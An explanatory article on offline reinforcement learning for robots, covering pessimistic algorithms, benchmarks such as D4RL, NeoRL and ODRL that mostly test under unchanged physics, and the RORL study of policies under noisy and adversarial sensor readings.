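# How well policies learned from fixed data hold up under changed physics, faulty sensing and real hardware

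## Learning from fixed data, and how deployment can differ

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something, such as a robot or a cooling plant, by choosing actions that earn a high total reward. The program usually learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it instead has to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, entirely from a fixed dataset of past interactions. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give health care as a case where this may be the only workable approach. Nobody would let a half-trained policy experiment on patients, but hospitals already have records of real treatments.

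A policy learned from fixed data may be deployed with sensors, motors or physics that differ from those behind the data. It can fail under these changes even if it learned well, and the usual benchmarks seldom test for this.

### States, actions and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For a walking robot, the state contains the joint angles and speeds, the action is a set of motor torques, and the reward might be the distance covered in that step. The policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

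The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ gives the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Q-learning estimates it by repeating the Bellman update, which sets the value of an action to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Suppose the robot takes a short step, earns a reward of 1, and lands in a state where the best next action has an estimated value of 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the new estimate for the short step is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A robot has too many states for a table, so a neural network, called the Q-network or critic, stores the estimates. Because torques are continuous, the maximum over actions is hard to compute, so many algorithms train a second network, the actor, to output the action with the highest estimated value.

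### Why the values go wrong

The Bellman update takes the maximum value over all actions, including ones missing from the dataset. Suppose every logged robot that reached the state in the example took another short step, worth 10. The network still estimates a value for a long stride, which no robot tried. If that estimate is 14, the update uses it and raises the value of the earlier step to 13.6, even though a long stride might end in a fall. Later updates spread the error to earlier states.

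*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this extrapolation error. The network may not overestimate unfamiliar actions on average, but choosing the action with the highest estimate favours those it does overestimate. An online learner would try the long stride, fall, and correct the estimate, but a fixed dataset offers no such correction.

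The experiments used DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One dataset contained all one million steps taken by a noisy learner, and another came from a trained expert. In the most telling comparison, two agents learned at the same time, with the same algorithm, from an identical stream of data, but only one of them controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial. When the agent without control learned from the expert data, its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn at all.

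Errors also build up as the policy runs, because one error can take the robot to a posture outside the data, where the low error rate no longer applies. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with an easier problem, in which the dataset labels every state with the correct action. If the learned policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data, the best available bound on its mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\epsilon$. The bound grows only as $H\epsilon$ if the learner can also collect labels in the states that its own policy reaches. For an error rate of one in a thousand and an episode of a thousand steps, that is the difference between about one mistake and, at worst, a mistake at every step.

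### Forms of pessimism

The remedies are called pessimism, or conservatism. They assign low value to actions that the data covers poorly, or keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, which is the policy or mix of policies that produced the dataset.

BCQ, Fujimoto and colleagues' algorithm, stays close to the data by restricting which actions the policy can choose. A generative model trained on the dataset generates several actions that resemble those logged in similar states. A second network can adjust each action within a small range, and BCQ selects the one the Q-network rates highest. BCQ amounts to imitating the data (behaviour cloning) if it generates only one action and doesn't adjust it, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of actions and the adjustment range grow.

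TD3+BC reaches a similar end with one extra term. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took TD3, an existing online actor-critic algorithm, and trained its actor to maximise

$$\lambda Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2$$

where $a$ is the logged action and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches the method for that reason: the whole trade-off between improving on the data and staying near it fits in one line.

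*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduces CQL, which adds a penalty to the Q-function's training loss. The penalty lowers the Q-values of actions the current policy favours and raises those of logged actions. In the example, the long stride's value falls from 14 and the short step's rises from 10, until the stride no longer has the higher value. The paper proves that, with a large enough penalty, the policy's expected value under the learned Q-function does not exceed its true value. This guarantee applies only to the average, so the values of single actions may still be too high, especially for actions common in the data.

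IQL avoids having to estimate the value of unseen actions. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum with an upper expectile, a lopsided average over the actions in the data. At a setting of 0.5 it equals the mean, and as the setting nears 1 it approaches the value of the best logged action. At 0.9, errors on values above the estimate weigh nine times as much as errors on values below it. The policy is then trained by a weighted form of cloning, which copies good logged actions more strongly than poor ones. Kostrikov et al. acknowledge that this last step also mildly constrains the learned policy towards the behaviour policy.

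EDAC uses an ensemble, several networks trained on the same task. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) first tested a plain version, SAC-N, which trains $N$ Q-networks and always uses the lowest estimate. Where data is plentiful, the estimates agree and the minimum is close to the mean. On unfamiliar actions they disagree, and the minimum falls well below the mean. An and colleagues interpret this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and could be removed with more. SAC-N sometimes needed very many networks, 500 on one Hopper dataset, because their estimates tended to slope the same way around the logged actions and so happened to agree just outside the data. EDAC adds a term that makes the slopes differ, which cut the number of networks needed to as little as a tenth. *Epistemic Robust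 Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still identifies ensemble size as the drawback of SAC-N.

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) applies the same caution to a learned simulator. It trains an ensemble of models to predict the next state and reward, trains the policy on their predictions, and subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the prediction is uncertain. If the penalty bounds the model's error, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real return. In practice, MOPO bases the penalty on the largest standard deviation that any single model predicts, rather than on disagreement between models. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later found that the variance of the whole ensemble tracked the true error more closely and often gave better policies.

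A policy trained with MOPO's kind of pessimism can still go beyond the behaviour in its data. Yu and colleagues took logs of a simulated two-legged runner and relabelled them with a reward for jumping. MOPO's policy achieved a return of about 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best logged episode and 1,070 for the best model-free rival. Most of these algorithms are now at least five years old, but they are still in use. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark released in October 2026, includes TD3+BC, IQL and MOPO among its standard baselines.

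### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

All of these methods address a gap between the dataset and the learned policy, usually called distributional shift. It arises even when the robot, the floor and the sensors stay the same, because the new policy does things that the old one did not. According to Kumar and colleagues, the Q-function is evaluated on unfamiliar actions during training but never on unfamiliar states, because every update starts from a logged transition; unfamiliar states appear only when the finished policy runs and drifts away from the logged paths.

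Deployment shift is a difference between the nominal environment, where the data was collected, and the environment where the policy is used. For example, the floor may be wetter, or a motor may have worn. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) write in *RORL* that "conservatism is not the only concern" in real use, citing sensor errors and mismatched models. In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) similarly distinguish mismatches that arise within the nominal environment from discrepancies between training and deployment.

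The guarantees of pessimistic methods cover only the mismatch between the dataset and the learned policy. The lower bounds in CQL and MOPO both apply to the policy's value under the dynamics that generated the dataset. If the data come from a dry floor and the robot is then run on ice, the policy's true value changes, but the bound still describes its value on the dry floor. Collecting more data from the dry floor does not reduce uncertainty about the effect of ice. In Kumar and colleagues' analysis, the penalty that CQL needs shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, but only because sampling error disappears.

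Pessimism may still affect robustness as a side effect. Whether it helps or hurts depends largely on what the logs contain and which part of the system has changed. A policy that stays near well-covered states avoids regions where its value estimates are unreliable, which could leave it some margin when conditions change slightly. Ayabe and colleagues argue that pessimism can hurt when motors are faulty. If good performance under the fault requires commands outside a fixed distance from the behaviour policy, a method that enforces that distance cannot generally be expected to learn them from clean data. Suppose a knee motor delivers only 80% of the commanded torque. To get 10 newton-metres, the policy must command 12.5, and if the logs contain nothing above 11, a strict constraint rules that out. They note that a dataset broad enough to contain the stronger commands could still support a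 robust policy.

### Where a shift enters the loop

A walking robot repeats a cycle in which its sensors measure the state, the policy computes an action, the motors carry it out, and the body and floor determine the next state. Chen and colleagues classify deployment shifts by where they enter this cycle.

An observation perturbation is an error in what the sensors report. For example, if the knee is bent at 30 degrees but the encoder reads 32, the policy responds to a posture that the robot does not have. The error does not change the robot's true state directly, but a wrong response soon does. Yang and colleagues scale the sensor readings to a common range and allow each one to be off by at most $\epsilon$, so the observed state lies in a small region around the true state. The error may be random noise, or an adversary may choose the worst point in the region.

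In an action perturbation, the sensor reading and the command are correct, but the motors execute a different action, as with the worn knee motor. Ayabe and colleagues write the executed action as the command plus a fraction of itself. A fraction of −0.2 at the knee turns a commanded 10 newton-metres into 8. Both the reward and the next state depend on the executed torque.

Dynamics shift changes how the body or its surroundings respond to the same executed action in the same state, as when the floor is icy or the body carries a heavy backpack. The effect on the policy can be much like that of a weak motor, since in both cases a familiar command produces an unfamiliar next state. The distinction matters for repair and for theory. Robust Markov decision processes, for example, model uncertainty in the dynamics, and the goal is to find the policy with the best worst-case performance.

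Delay makes signals arrive late without changing their content. At fifty control steps a second, a two-step lag means that each torque arrives 40 milliseconds after the posture it was meant for. In a simulated hopping task, Chen and colleagues found that delay reduced the strongest policies' scores by about two-thirds, because late action on a balancing gait means "a fall rather than a slower trajectory". The same lag might do little harm to a slow arm on a fixed base.

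The list also includes changes to rewards and to scenes, such as new lighting or a moved goal. Changes to rewards matter less here because a finished policy no longer learns from them, and changes to scenes matter mainly for robots that steer by camera.

### Measuring what survives

Experiments on test-time robustness need a measure of how much performance a finished policy keeps. Retention is the return under a shift divided by the same policy's nominal return. For two invented walking policies on the same icy floor:

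- Policy A: 2,000 under the shift ÷ 4,000 nominal = 0.50
- Policy B: 900 under the shift ÷ 1,000 nominal = 0.90

A travels more than twice as far as B on ice, although B looks far more robust when judged by retention alone. A policy that barely moves can lose only a little return when conditions change, so a pessimistic algorithm that stays close to poor data can have high retention. Retention therefore means little without the nominal return.

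Retention is safest for comparing shifts on a single policy, because the nominal performance in the denominator stays fixed. Chen and colleagues use it this way for a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot motions. At the largest changes tested, the model kept 95% of its nominal performance under altered gravity and 33% under image blur.

Retention also depends on which return is counted as zero. Much of the literature, including work on the widely used D4RL datasets, reports normalised scores on which a random policy earns about 0 and an expert about 100. If a random policy earns 500 in the example, subtracting that from every return lowers A's retention to 0.43 and B's to 0.80, even though neither robot walks any differently. The ratio is not meaningful for a policy whose nominal return is near zero or negative.

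Even a policy's nominal return can vary widely between episodes, which a single average hides. Fujimoto and Gu ran trained policies for ten episodes each in the unaltered environment and compared the worst episode with the mean. Policies trained online with TD3 usually varied little, but every offline algorithm they tried, including their own, sometimes produced episodes far below its average. They suspect the cause is poor generalisation to states outside the data. When retention is calculated from only a few episodes, failures that would have happened in the unaltered environment can therefore be mistaken for effects of the changed conditions.

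## The D4RL benchmark, which tests policies where the data came from

D4RL is a public collection of datasets and simulated tasks on which researchers compare offline algorithms. Earlier studies mostly borrowed tasks from online reinforcement learning and had no agreed way to test the results. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) supplied shared datasets, a shared score and reference results for existing algorithms. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counted it as one of the two most widely accepted offline benchmarks, along with RL Unplugged, which draws on Atari games and simulated control tasks.

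### Datasets and scores

The tasks range from a ball rolling through a maze to a robot hand hammering a nail and a car driving through a simulated town. The walking and running tasks matter most here because later benchmarks reuse them. They include the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d. All three run in a physics simulator called MuJoCo.

Each robot comes with several datasets, which differ in the skill of the behaviour policy:

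- Random: one million steps from a network with untrained, random weights.
- Medium: one million steps from a partly trained policy. Fu and colleagues trained it in the simulator with soft actor-critic (SAC), an online algorithm, and stopped early.
- Medium-replay: everything SAC did on the way to the medium level, including its first clumsy attempts. For Hopper this comes to 200,920 steps.
- Medium-expert: equal parts medium and expert data, two million steps in all.
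- Expert: steps from a fully trained policy.

Returns have a different scale on each robot, so D4RL converts them to a normalised score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{J - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{expert}} - J_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $J$ is the average return of the policy under test, $J_{\text{random}}$ that of a policy acting at random, and $J_{\text{expert}}$ that of an expert, which for these robots is a SAC agent trained online. On Hopper, the random policy earns −20.27 and the expert 3,234.3. A policy with a return of 1,607 therefore scores

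$$100 \times \frac{1607 + 20.27}{3234.3 + 20.27} = 100 \times \frac{1627.27}{3254.57} \approx 50$$

A robot could get a score of 50 by hopping well and falling halfway through the episode, or by hopping slowly to the end. Scores can also exceed 100. CQL, the algorithm that lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, scored 111 on Walker2d's medium-expert data.

### One simulator for the data and the test

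The whole procedure for Hopper's medium dataset runs as follows:

1. SAC learns to hop in the Hopper simulator, and the researchers stop it early.
2. They run the half-trained policy in the same simulator and record a million steps.
3. An offline algorithm trains on the recording, with no access to the simulator.
4. The researchers put the finished policy into the Hopper simulator, with the same gravity, friction, body and sensors as in step 2, and average its return over several episodes.
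5. They convert the average to a normalised score.

Steps 2 and 4 use the same environment, so the score is a nominal return on a different scale. It provides the denominator of retention, but the procedure doesn't measure the numerator. The maze tasks are a slight exception because the test goal may differ from the goals the robot pursued in the data, though the walls and the robot's body stay the same.

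D4RL tests policies in the environment that produced the data, so a low score must come from the data, the algorithm or chance. This makes it good at exposing the gap between the dataset and the learned policy. On Hopper's medium data, SAC trained without pessimism scored 0.8, behaviour cloning scored 29.0, and BCQ, which restricts the policy to actions resembling the logged ones, scored 54.5. The benchmark also shows whether an algorithm can join pieces of different episodes, such as a logged route from A to B and another from B to C. On one dataset from a medium-sized maze, CQL scored 61.2 and the nine other methods compared all scored zero.

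D4RL does not measure test-time robustness. Suppose two Hopper policies both score 50, but one leans so far forward that it would slip if the floor had 10% less friction. The two would still rank equally on D4RL. Even the nominal environment has little random variation, which Fu and colleagues list among the properties that their benchmark does not explore in depth.

### Why researchers test this way

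Fu and colleagues considered testing policies on real systems but rejected the idea for practical reasons. A new policy takes actions that the logs do not contain, so somebody has to run it to find out what happens, and other laboratories can't easily repeat a trial on one group's robot. Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from logged data alone, but its estimates were too unreliable. In a 2017 contest on placing advertisements, they varied so much that the organisers could not statistically separate the top entries from the baseline, despite a huge dataset. A simulator measures a policy's return accurately and cheaply, and anybody can repeat the test.

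Keeping the environment fixed also isolates the difficulty of learning without exploration. If a benchmark changed the friction too, a low score could mean either that the algorithm had learned badly from the logs or that it had learned a good gait for the original friction.

Researchers have a reason to reuse the tests in earlier papers, since doing so keeps results comparable. Fu and colleagues kept the three MuJoCo robots partly for consistency with earlier work. This habit becomes more of a problem as scores approach the top of the scale. *D5RL* (2024) warns that the most widely used datasets are "increasingly saturating in performance" and may not reflect realistic tasks. To address this, it offers more varied data and simulations modelled on real robots.

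### Tuning by trial run

Offline algorithms have settings to choose, such as the weight $\lambda$ in TD3+BC. A researcher with a simulator can train a policy at each of ten settings, run all ten, and report the best. Fu and colleagues criticised earlier work for tuning this way, because a hospital or a power plant cannot try out ten policies before choosing one.

Tuning with trial runs in the simulator hides fragility in two ways. It removes policies that fail once they drift away from the logged states, a failure that a user without a simulator would discover only after deployment. It also favours settings that suit that particular simulator. Suppose one setting scores 80 on the nominal floor and 40 on a slightly slippery one, while another scores 75 and 70. Tuning on the nominal floor would select the first.

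In *NeoRL*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) measured how much depends on these trial runs. They collected hundreds of trained Walker2d policies for each of nine datasets and used fitted Q evaluation, an off-policy method, to pick the best from logged data alone. On a scale from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, its first choices averaged 0.09, while a random choice would have averaged 0.43. The method did worse than random on all nine datasets. It learns a Q-function from fixed data, so it may well overrate unfamiliar actions in the same way as the policies it evaluates. The test covered one selection method on one robot, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any score that relied on trial runs.

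As a partial remedy, Fu and colleagues recommend tuning on some D4RL tasks and reporting results on others, for example tuning on HalfCheetah and testing on Hopper. This stops a researcher from fitting the settings to Hopper, but the Hopper policy is still tested under the same physics that produced its training data.

### The choice of shifts

Testing under changed conditions is also difficult because researchers must decide what to change and by how much. Two benchmarks that alter gravity do so by very different amounts. ODRL, a benchmark for changed physics, multiplies gravity by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5. RobustRLlib stays between 0.6 and 1.4, so its most extreme setting is milder than ODRL's mildest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of algorithms in RobustRLlib depends on the particular perturbations. A researcher could therefore choose shifts that favor a new method. In *Robust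 Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) complain that robust policies are often tested in one-off environments that may be "over-fitted to the proposed algorithms".

This is a good reason to fix the shifts in advance and report results over a range of strengths. It is a weaker reason to test no shifts at all, because leaving every condition unchanged is also a choice, and few real deployments will match those conditions. Measurements can make the choice of shifts less arbitrary. For their test of a two-armed robot, Chen and colleagues found from hardware logs that the delay between command and movement was 83 milliseconds, then tested shorter and longer delays.

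### Benchmarks that change the data

NeoRL also tests policies in the simulators that produced the data, but it makes the data more like an industrial log. Plant operators tend to repeat cautious, familiar actions, whereas many D4RL datasets come from learners that explored widely. Qin and colleagues therefore saved policies that reached about 25%, 50% and 75% of an expert's return and recorded as few as 99 episodes from them. Their tasks include the three MuJoCo robots, an industrial control simulator, stock trading and energy storage in buildings.

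They also changed what counts as success. On most tasks they added noise to a fifth of the recorded actions to imitate imperfect demonstrations. The noise lowered the behaviour policy's return, from 2,294 to 1,551 on Hopper's high-quality setting. An algorithm can therefore beat the average return in its data and still do worse than the controller already in use. In 153 of 306 comparisons, the offline algorithms failed to beat behaviour cloning. Only CQL was significantly better than cloning overall. MOPO, which trains on a learned simulator, was significantly worse, although it had the best results on HalfCheetah's low- and medium-quality data.

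The 2022 version of *NeoRL* lists three "reality gaps" in earlier benchmarks: overly exploratory data, a weakened baseline and no validation before deployment. All three concern the data or the procedure rather than changes in the environment after the data was recorded.

Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) came closer to deployment problems in *NeoRL-2*, which adds delayed effects, outside disturbances and very conservative data from automatic controllers. The delays and disturbances are part of the tasks, so they are present both when the data is recorded and when the policy is tested. A policy that copes with them has therefore learned a difficult environment, but it hasn't been tested in a new one. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) reports results on seven NeoRL-2 datasets, with tasks from industry, nuclear fusion and health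 care. Apart from the paper's own method, TD3+BC from 2021 did best overall, ahead of several newer and more complicated algorithms.

### Benchmarks that change the physics or the sensors

*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) separates the source domain, which supplies plenty of data, from the target domain, where the policy has to perform. It uses D4RL's MuJoCo datasets for the source and alters the robot or its surroundings for the target. It changes gravity, friction and the size of limbs, and restricts the movement of joints as if they were broken. In some tasks it rearranges a maze instead of changing the robot.

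No algorithm did best in every case, and none achieved a meaningful return when the maze changed. Simply mixing the data from both domains often worked as well as methods designed for changed physics. The form of pessimism also seemed to matter, since with expert source data, penalties on the Q-values, as in CQL, could outperform terms that make the policy imitate the data.

The result most directly relevant to D4RL comes from Lyu and colleagues, who compared learning curves on a four-legged robot with reduced friction and on Walker2d with a damaged foot joint. One algorithm did well in the target domain and poorly in the source, while two others did the reverse. They conclude that performance in the source domain does not reliably predict performance in the target. The comparison covers only two tasks, and all the algorithms could also learn from some target data. A policy trained only on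 the nominal environment might show a closer link between the two. Still, the result gives no support for treating a high nominal score as a sign of robustness.

ODRL also differs from sudden deployment because it measures how well an algorithm adapts with a little experience of the new physics. Its fixed target datasets for robots contain 5,000 steps, compared with a million in a typical D4RL dataset, and its online experiments allow 100,000 steps in the target domain.

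Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark by Gu and colleagues, has more than sixty tasks and can alter observations, rewards, actions and physics, either at random or through an adversary. In one version, a large language model receives the task description, current state and reward, and outputs a false state for the policy to act on. Gu and colleagues tested standard, robust, safe and multi-agent algorithms and found serious weaknesses in every group, even when only one of these elements was altered. They did not test offline algorithms as a separate group, so the results do not show whether pessimism helps.

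*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) trained agents online to land a spacecraft and drive on a motorway, then attacked only their observations. The strongest attack on the SAC lander repeatedly adjusted the sensor readings in the direction that most disrupted the policy. Averaged over the tested attack strengths, the lander kept 59% of its nominal return. A simple defence, averaging the last three observations, raised this to 75%.

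The same defence cut the SAC driver's result to about 54% of its nominal return, although the attacks alone had barely affected it. Testing on only one of these tasks would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. The results also illustrate the problem with ratios, since a poorly trained lander appeared to keep between 128% and 147% of its nominal return under attack. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to its weak initial performance, which small errors sometimes improved by accident.

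### Benchmarks that change the task

Studies of generalisation usually keep the rules of the environment the same and test the policy in new situations. Mediratta, You and colleagues did this for fixed datasets in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) still cites. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) runs such a test on Procgen, a set of video games that generate their own levels. The training data comes from 200 levels of each game, and the policy is then tested on new levels. The games were chosen partly because offline methods had done badly on them.

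A new level can put walls and enemies in unfamiliar places, so a policy that succeeds there has learned more than a fixed route. But a jump still covers the same distance. Success on new levels therefore gives little information about a robot whose motors have weakened, where the same command has a different effect.

| Benchmark | What changes between the data and the test | Algorithms in the main experiments |
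|---|---|---|
| D4RL | Nothing, apart from the goal in some mazes | Offline, with some baselines |
| NeoRL | Nothing; the data is narrower and smaller | Offline |
| NeoRL-2 | Nothing; the tasks already contain delays and disturbances | Offline |
| ODRL | Physics, the robot's body or the maze | Methods that also learn from target data |
| Robust-Gymnasium | Observations, rewards, actions or physics | Standard, robust, safe and multi-agent |
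| RoAd-RL | Observations | Online |
| Procgen | Game levels | Offline and online, depending on the study |

Chen and colleagues make a similar comparison of robustness benchmarks, counting how many of four components each one alters in its reported tests: observations, actions, dynamics, and rewards or costs. ODRL and RoAd-RL each alter one, and RRLS, a suite for continuous control, alters two. RWRL, an older suite for practical problems, alters three and is the only earlier benchmark on the list that tests delay. Robust-Gymnasium alters all four. Only RobustRLlib gets full marks in every category of the comparison, but Chen and colleagues both created it and chose the categories. It fills an important gap by testing offline algorithms on a shared set of shifts.

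### What offline papers use now

Recent papers still use benchmarks that keep the physics unchanged. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) reports results on D4RL and on the three MuJoCo robots in NeoRL, and the January 2026 paper on automatic constraints uses NeoRL-2. Although the first title includes the word "robust", none of these benchmarks tests whether a policy still works when conditions change after training.

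The same arrangement appears in research on tokamaks, machines that confine hot plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion. In its tokamak experiments, *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the real machine with an ensemble of models trained on the machine's operating records. The same models generate the training data and evaluate the finished policies, so if they all misjudge how the plasma responds to heating, a policy can learn the error and still score well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026) offers a public benchmark with four control tasks, and its test environment also relies on dynamics learned from historical records.

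*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) ran a policy on the real machine, DIII-D. Training used smooth plasma measurements computed after each experiment, but the live controller had to act on noisier estimates. The machine's behaviour also changed over time, whereas offline methods usually assume fixed dynamics. The chosen policy, trained on an ensemble of models with built-in randomness, achieved meaningful control in a small number of real trials.

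## Noisy and adversarial observations: the RORL experiments

Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning (RORL) is an algorithm designed to cope with false sensor readings. Yang and colleagues developed it in 2022 after an experiment with CQL, which lowers the values of unfamiliar actions. They trained CQL on the medium dataset for Walker2d, the simulated two-legged robot, and then added errors to the trained policy's observations.

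An attacker could shift each rescaled sensor reading by at most $\epsilon$ standard deviations. If the knee angle has a standard deviation of 20 degrees, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 allows an error of up to two degrees. Within these limits, the attacker looked for the false observation that changed the policy's action the most. The policy's return dropped significantly even when $\epsilon$ was very small.

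The likely cause was CQL's Q-function. When Yang and colleagues kept a logged action fixed and shifted the state slightly, its estimated value changed sharply. CQL compares actions within a state but does not require neighbouring states to have similar values. Its estimates might favour a short step when the knee is bent at 30 degrees and a hard kick at 32, even though the short step suits both postures. The policy learns from these estimates, so its actions change sharply too.

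### Why smoothing is risky without new data

One remedy, already used in online reinforcement learning, is smoothing, which trains the Q-function to give similar values to a state and its close neighbours. With a fixed dataset, however, smoothing can spread high values into regions without data.

Suppose the logs contain long strides with the body leaning forward by 10 degrees, which have a value of 10, but none at 12 degrees, where a long stride would make the robot fall. Smoothing pulls the value of a long stride at 12 degrees up towards 10, which creates the kind of extrapolation error that pessimism is meant to prevent.

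Smoothing had mixed results when Yang and colleagues added it to existing algorithms. It made CQL considerably more robust, especially to large errors. With EDAC, the ensemble method that makes its networks' slopes differ, smoothing helped slightly under the largest attacks but lowered performance under attack overall. IQL improved a little on Walker2d and Hopper and hardly at all on HalfCheetah.

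### RORL's three additions

RORL takes the lowest estimate of ten Q-networks, as SAC-N does, and adds two terms to their training loss and one to the policy's.

The first is an asymmetric smoothing loss. For a logged state $s$ and action $a$, let $\hat{s}$ be a nearby state and let $\delta = Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(s,a)$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \max_{\hat{s}} \left[(1-\tau)\max(\delta,0)^2 + \tau\min(\delta,0)^2\right]$$

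With $\tau$ below 0.5, the loss punishes a neighbour's value more for being too high than for being too low. Yang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.2. Suppose the logged pair has a value of 10:

- If the neighbour's value is 12, then $\delta = 2$ and the loss is 0.8 × 2² = 3.2.
- If the neighbour's value is 8, then $\delta = -2$ and the loss is 0.2 × 2² = 0.8.

The loss therefore penalises an overestimate four times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. Taking the maximum concentrates training on the worst nearby state. In practice, RORL samples 10 or 20 nearby states and keeps the one with the largest loss.

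The second addition is a penalty on unfamiliar actions at these nearby states. The current policy proposes an action $\hat{a}$ at $\hat{s}$, and RORL measures how much its $K$ networks disagree about the value:

$$u(\hat{s},\hat{a}) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(Q_k(\hat{s},\hat{a}) - \bar{Q}(\hat{s},\hat{a})\right)^2}$$

Here $\bar{Q}$ is the networks' average estimate. Each network trains towards its own current estimate minus $u$. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 3, a network that estimates 11 gets a target of 8. The target keeps falling with each update while the networks disagree, so RORL usually weakens the penalty during training to stop the values from becoming far too low. PBRL, an earlier ensemble method, penalised unfamiliar actions only at logged states, and RORL also penalises them at nearby states.

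The third addition smooths the policy directly. The policy's loss includes

$$\beta_P \max_{\hat{s}} D_J\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\right)$$

where $\beta_P$ is a weight and $D_J$ measures the difference between two probability distributions over actions. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of this kind, in both directions. The term makes the policy respond similarly to a true reading and a slightly false one.

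Yang and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified version of RORL, in which rewards and dynamics are linear in known features $\phi(s,a)$. The uncertainty penalty is then proportional to $\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1} \phi}$, where the matrix $\Lambda$ measures how well the data covers each direction in feature space. Smoothing adds to $\Lambda$, which shrinks the penalty and gives a tighter bound than PBRL's on the gap between the learned policy and the optimal one. Like the bounds for CQL and MOPO, this one covers only the nominal environment, so the evidence for robustness comes from the experiments.

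### Three ways to falsify an observation

Yang and colleagues used three attacks, each limited to an error of $\epsilon$ on every rescaled reading:

- **Random:** the false state comes from a uniform random draw within the limits.
- **Action-difference:** the attacker chooses the false state that maximises $D_J$ between the policy's responses to the true and false states.
- **Minimum-Q:** the attacker chooses the false state that minimises $Q(s,\pi(\hat{s}))$, the estimated value in the true state of the action that the false reading provokes.

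Suppose the knee is really at 30 degrees and the attacker can report anything from 28 to 32. The action-difference attack picks the reading that changes the motor command most, even if the new command is harmless. The minimum-Q attack looks for a reading that leads to a bad command for a knee at 30 degrees.

The second and third attacks each had two versions. The simple version tries 50 random false states and keeps the worst. The stronger version starts from 20 random states and uses the networks' gradients to improve each one in ten steps. Including random noise, there were five attacks.

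### Results under attack

Yang and colleagues trained RORL, EDAC and plain SAC-N on the medium datasets for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. EDAC and SAC-N also had ten networks each, and the results list SAC-N as SAC-10. They trained each algorithm with four random seeds and tested it at attack radii from 0 to 0.3. The table gives normalised scores averaged over these radii.

| Dataset | Attack | RORL | EDAC | SAC-10 |
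|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Random | 58.6 | 59.2 | 60.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Minimum-Q, with gradients | 28.2 | 25.0 | 25.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Average of all five | 43.6 | 40.0 | 41.1 |
| Walker2d | Random | 94.1 | 95.1 | 48.2 |
| Walker2d | Minimum-Q, with gradients | 43.3 | 35.9 | 18.5 |
| Walker2d | Average of all five | 71.2 | 59.7 | 31.2 |
| Hopper | Random | 84.8 | 72.2 | 0.8 |
| Hopper | Minimum-Q, with gradients | 34.7 | 23.7 | 1.4 |
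| Hopper | Average of all five | 60.7 | 49.9 | 1.0 |

RORL had the best average score on all three robots. It led EDAC by about 11 points on Walker2d and Hopper, but its lead on HalfCheetah was small. Its advantage came mainly under deliberate attacks, and under random noise it was slightly behind EDAC on two of the three robots. The strongest attack still cut RORL's Walker2d score to less than half of its score under random noise.

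SAC-10 is a poor baseline on Hopper because it already failed without any attack, scoring 0.8, so it had almost no performance to lose. Its score was slightly higher under the strongest attack than under random noise. The comparison with EDAC is more informative.

RORL also did well without false observations, averaging 85.7 across fifteen D4RL datasets, compared with 82.9 for EDAC as published and 70.2 for CQL. The published EDAC used up to 50 networks on Hopper. When Yang and colleagues ran EDAC with ten networks, its average fell to 71.2.

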